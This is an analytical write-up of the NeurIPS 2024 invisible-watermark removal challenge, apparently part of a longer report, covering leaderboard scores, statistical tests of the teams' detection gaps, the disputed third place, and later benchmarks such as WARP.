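Shamshad and colleagues published the three leading scores in each track. They entered as MBZUAI (Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, in the United Arab Emirates). The Sharif entries came from a student at Sharif University of Technology in Iran who competed alone. UFL presumably stands for the University of Florida. The last column gives A as a number of images.

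Black-box track:

| Rank | Team | A | Q | Total | Watermarks still found, of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MBZUAI | 0.043 | 0.136 | 0.143 | 13 |
| 2 | Sharif | 0.063 | 0.158 | 0.170 | 19 |
| 3 | UFL | 0.087 | 0.177 | 0.197 | 26 |

Beige-box track:

| Rank | Team | A | Q | Total | Watermarks still found, of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MBZUAI | 0.037 | 0.153 | 0.157 | 11 |
| 2 | Sony | 0.050 | 0.176 | 0.183 | 15 |
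| 3 | Sharif | 0.127 | 0.222 | 0.256 | 38 |

In both tables, the team with the better total also has the better A and Q, so the teams' order doesn't depend on how the formula weighs detection against quality or on the constant missing from the published version of Q.

The gaps in detection are small. Shamshad and colleagues describe their lead over the runners-up in detection score as 26% in the beige-box track and 31.7% in the black-box track, which amounts to four images and six images. A rough test of whether such a gap would reappear on a new set of similar images divides it by the square root of the two counts added together:

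z = (b − a) / √(a + b)

Here a and b are the numbers of watermarks still found in the two teams' images. Chance alone produces a z of at least 2 or at most −2 about one time in twenty.

| Comparison | Gap in images | z |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box: MBZUAI and Sharif | 6 | 1.1 |
| Black-box: Sharif and UFL | 7 | 1.0 |
| Beige-box: MBZUAI and Sony | 4 | 0.8 |
| Beige-box: Sony and Sharif | 23 | 3.2 |

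Only the gap between Sony and Sharif is clearly larger than chance would explain. The test is somewhat too cautious because it treats the teams as if they had different images. If all 13 of MBZUAI's failures in the black-box track were among Sharif's 19, two equally good teams would produce a result this one-sided only one time in 32. The same calculation for the four-image gap in the beige-box track gives one in eight, which is still weak evidence.

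Image quality decided the ranking, so the order is more secure than the detection gaps suggest. If Sony had removed every watermark without changing its quality score (Q), its total would have been 0.176, still worse than MBZUAI's 0.157. Sharif's black-box total would have been 0.158, against MBZUAI's 0.143. Perfect removal would not have moved either third-placed team up a place. The track averages don't show how much the damage varied from image to image, so they can't establish how reliable the quality gaps are.

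### Third place in the black-box track

TRAILS listed Sony third in the black-box track, while Shamshad and colleagues listed UFL. TRAILS did not say who came second in that track, but the two accounts agree on the other places it reported.

*Winning Solution to the NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge*, the winners' slides by Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, lists the same scores under what look like the names of people or accounts. Sharif appears as "Team-Jafari" in both tracks, and Sony's beige-box entry appears as "Team-Asky". The third-placed black-box entry appears as "Team-Yepenh", which suggests that it was not Sony's, although two Sony employees could have entered separately. The slides mislabel the black-box table as a second beige-box table, but the scores make clear which track it belongs to.

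This supports UFL as third by score, though the slides and the paper come from the same people and so aren't independent sources. Both accounts could be right if UFL was third on the leaderboard and Sony moved up after the checks, for example because UFL chose not to share its code. TRAILS could also have made a mistake. The abstract of the technical report doesn't help resolve this because it names no teams. For now, it seems most likely that UFL had the third-best score, but it is uncertain who received the prize.

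### The entry with no watermarks left

Serzhenko and colleagues report an A of zero and a Q of 0.130, which would total 0.130. That is better than the winning beige-box score of 0.157, yet the team finished fifth. The reported figures probably cover only the 150 StegaStamp images, which would explain the discrepancy. If the leaderboard order held, the team's total for the whole track was worse than Sharif's 0.256, so its Tree-Ring images must have scored far worse than its StegaStamp images.

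The result on StegaStamp is still strong. Finding no watermarks in 150 images is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 2%. The winners' attack seems to have left at least four StegaStamp watermarks, since the number of watermarks detected in their images rose from seven to 11 as they restored the quality of the StegaStamp half. Shamshad and colleagues give no separate total for those images, so the two attacks can't be compared on the overall score.

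### How much the leading teams removed

The organizers' main finding is that the top five teams in both tracks removed the watermarks from at least 89% of the images on average, while keeping image quality high. The top three averaged 94% in the black-box track and 93% in the beige-box track, so the fourth and fifth teams must have lowered the average. If the average in one of the tracks was exactly 89%, those two teams left about 50 watermarks each, or one in six, which is well behind the top three.

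The task was much harder for most participants. Suri, who did not place, tried many methods, found that most left most of the watermarks intact, and was surprised that image watermarks could be so robust. The winners also describe more than half a dozen failed approaches, which either left too many watermarks or visibly damaged the pictures. One was modelled on an attack in WAVES.

The best teams' results matter more than Suri's experience to a company that relies on watermarks, because other people can copy a method once its inventors publish it. Suri's experience shows how much protection a watermark gives against someone who has to work out an attack alone, and that protection lasts only until a better attack becomes public.

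According to TRAILS, the successful teams in both tracks tailored their attacks to each kind of watermark instead of treating every image alike. This agrees with the finding in WAVES that no single attack worked best on every watermark. Shamshad and colleagues also say that a tailored approach beat a uniform one on the black-box images, but they give no score for the uniform version. A company could respond by using several watermarks at random, but this would help only if attackers could not tell them apart.

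TRAILS reported that most of the eight watermarking pipelines were not robust enough against the top teams, but did not say which were more robust. Among the winners' four groups of black-box images, the 102 with no visible trace of a watermark were damaged the most, because the team had to alter them more heavily. A watermark that leaves no visible trace may therefore force attackers to damage the image more, even when it doesn't prevent removal. The comparison is loose, because the team sorted the images by eye.

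### Comparing the tracks

The winners scored slightly better overall in the black-box track, although they had less information there. The advantage came entirely from image quality, where their Q was 0.136, compared with 0.153 in the beige-box track. They left 11 watermarks in place in the beige-box track, where they had the labels, and 13 in the black-box track, a difference that chance could easily produce.

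Sharif's results differ more between the tracks, in the same direction. The student left 19 watermarks in the black-box images and 38 in the beige-box images, and damaged the black-box images less. Two entrants are too few to prove much, but the pattern suggests that the beige-box images were harder or that entrants put more work into the black-box track, which had most of the prize money.

The mix of watermarks alone could explain much of the difference in the winners' Q between the two tracks. On the six quality measures for which Shamshad and colleagues give figures, their Tree-Ring images scored about 0.07 worse than their StegaStamp images under the published weights. Tree-Ring made up half of the beige-box set. If it had made up a third, the team's Q would have been roughly 0.011 lower, about two thirds of the gap between the tracks. The black-box set also had difficult images, including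 the 102 without visible traces, so the two mixes can't be compared directly.

The winners were also better informed in the black-box track than its name implies. For 198 of the 300 black-box images, they reused all or part of the methods they had developed for the known watermarks in the beige-box track. Their black-box score therefore reflects what a team can do after studying two published watermarks in detail. An attacker without that preparation might do worse, though anyone can study those two watermarks.

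The organizers could have measured the effect of secrecy by giving labels for a common set of images to a random half of the teams, but they could hardly have kept the labels from the other teams in an open contest with a shared Slack channel.

### Released materials and later use

Ding and colleagues released the dataset, the evaluation toolkit and the competition results. The dataset consists of images that already carry watermarks, so researchers who study attacks can use it directly. Researchers with a new watermark need other images to embed it in, but they can still use the toolkit's quality measures and try the attacks that participants published.

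Teams in 2024 could test their images against the organizers' detectors only five times a day in each track, but a researcher who runs the scoring privately can test thousands of variations. A total below 0.143 on the same images would therefore not show that a new attack is better than the winners'.

So far, the participants' published attacks have had a more visible influence on later work than the dataset has. *DSC261 Final Report*, a student project, rebuilt and analysed the winners' methods for both tracks. Researchers at the winners' two institutions, MBZUAI and Michigan State University, have since developed RAVEN, an attack tested on 15 watermarking methods, according to MBZUAI's *The watermark that wasn't there* (2026).

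In *WARP*, Abud, Yakushev and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the largest benchmark in the field, covering 32 watermarking methods and 34 attacks. They cite the winners' attack on Tree-Ring, but their main tests use 1,000 images each from two public collections, COCO and DiffusionDB, instead of the competition's images. Their comparison of earlier frameworks includes WAVES but not Erasing the Invisible.

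Overwriting watermarks, an idea from the contest, reappears on a much larger scale in *WARP*. Two of the paper's co-authors, Serzhenko and Antsiferova, also worked on the contest entry that overwrote StegaStamp messages. They and their colleagues used each of the 26 methods that can mark a finished image to overwrite the watermarks of all 32 methods. Some watermarks that withstood ordinary distortions were highly vulnerable to overwriting.

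The detection rates in *WARP* are not directly comparable with the competition's A. For watermarks that carry a message, Abud and colleagues calculate the detection threshold from the message's length, assuming that a detector reads random digits from an unmarked image. The competition organizers measured their thresholds on 10,000 real images, which also accounts for detectors whose errors are not random.
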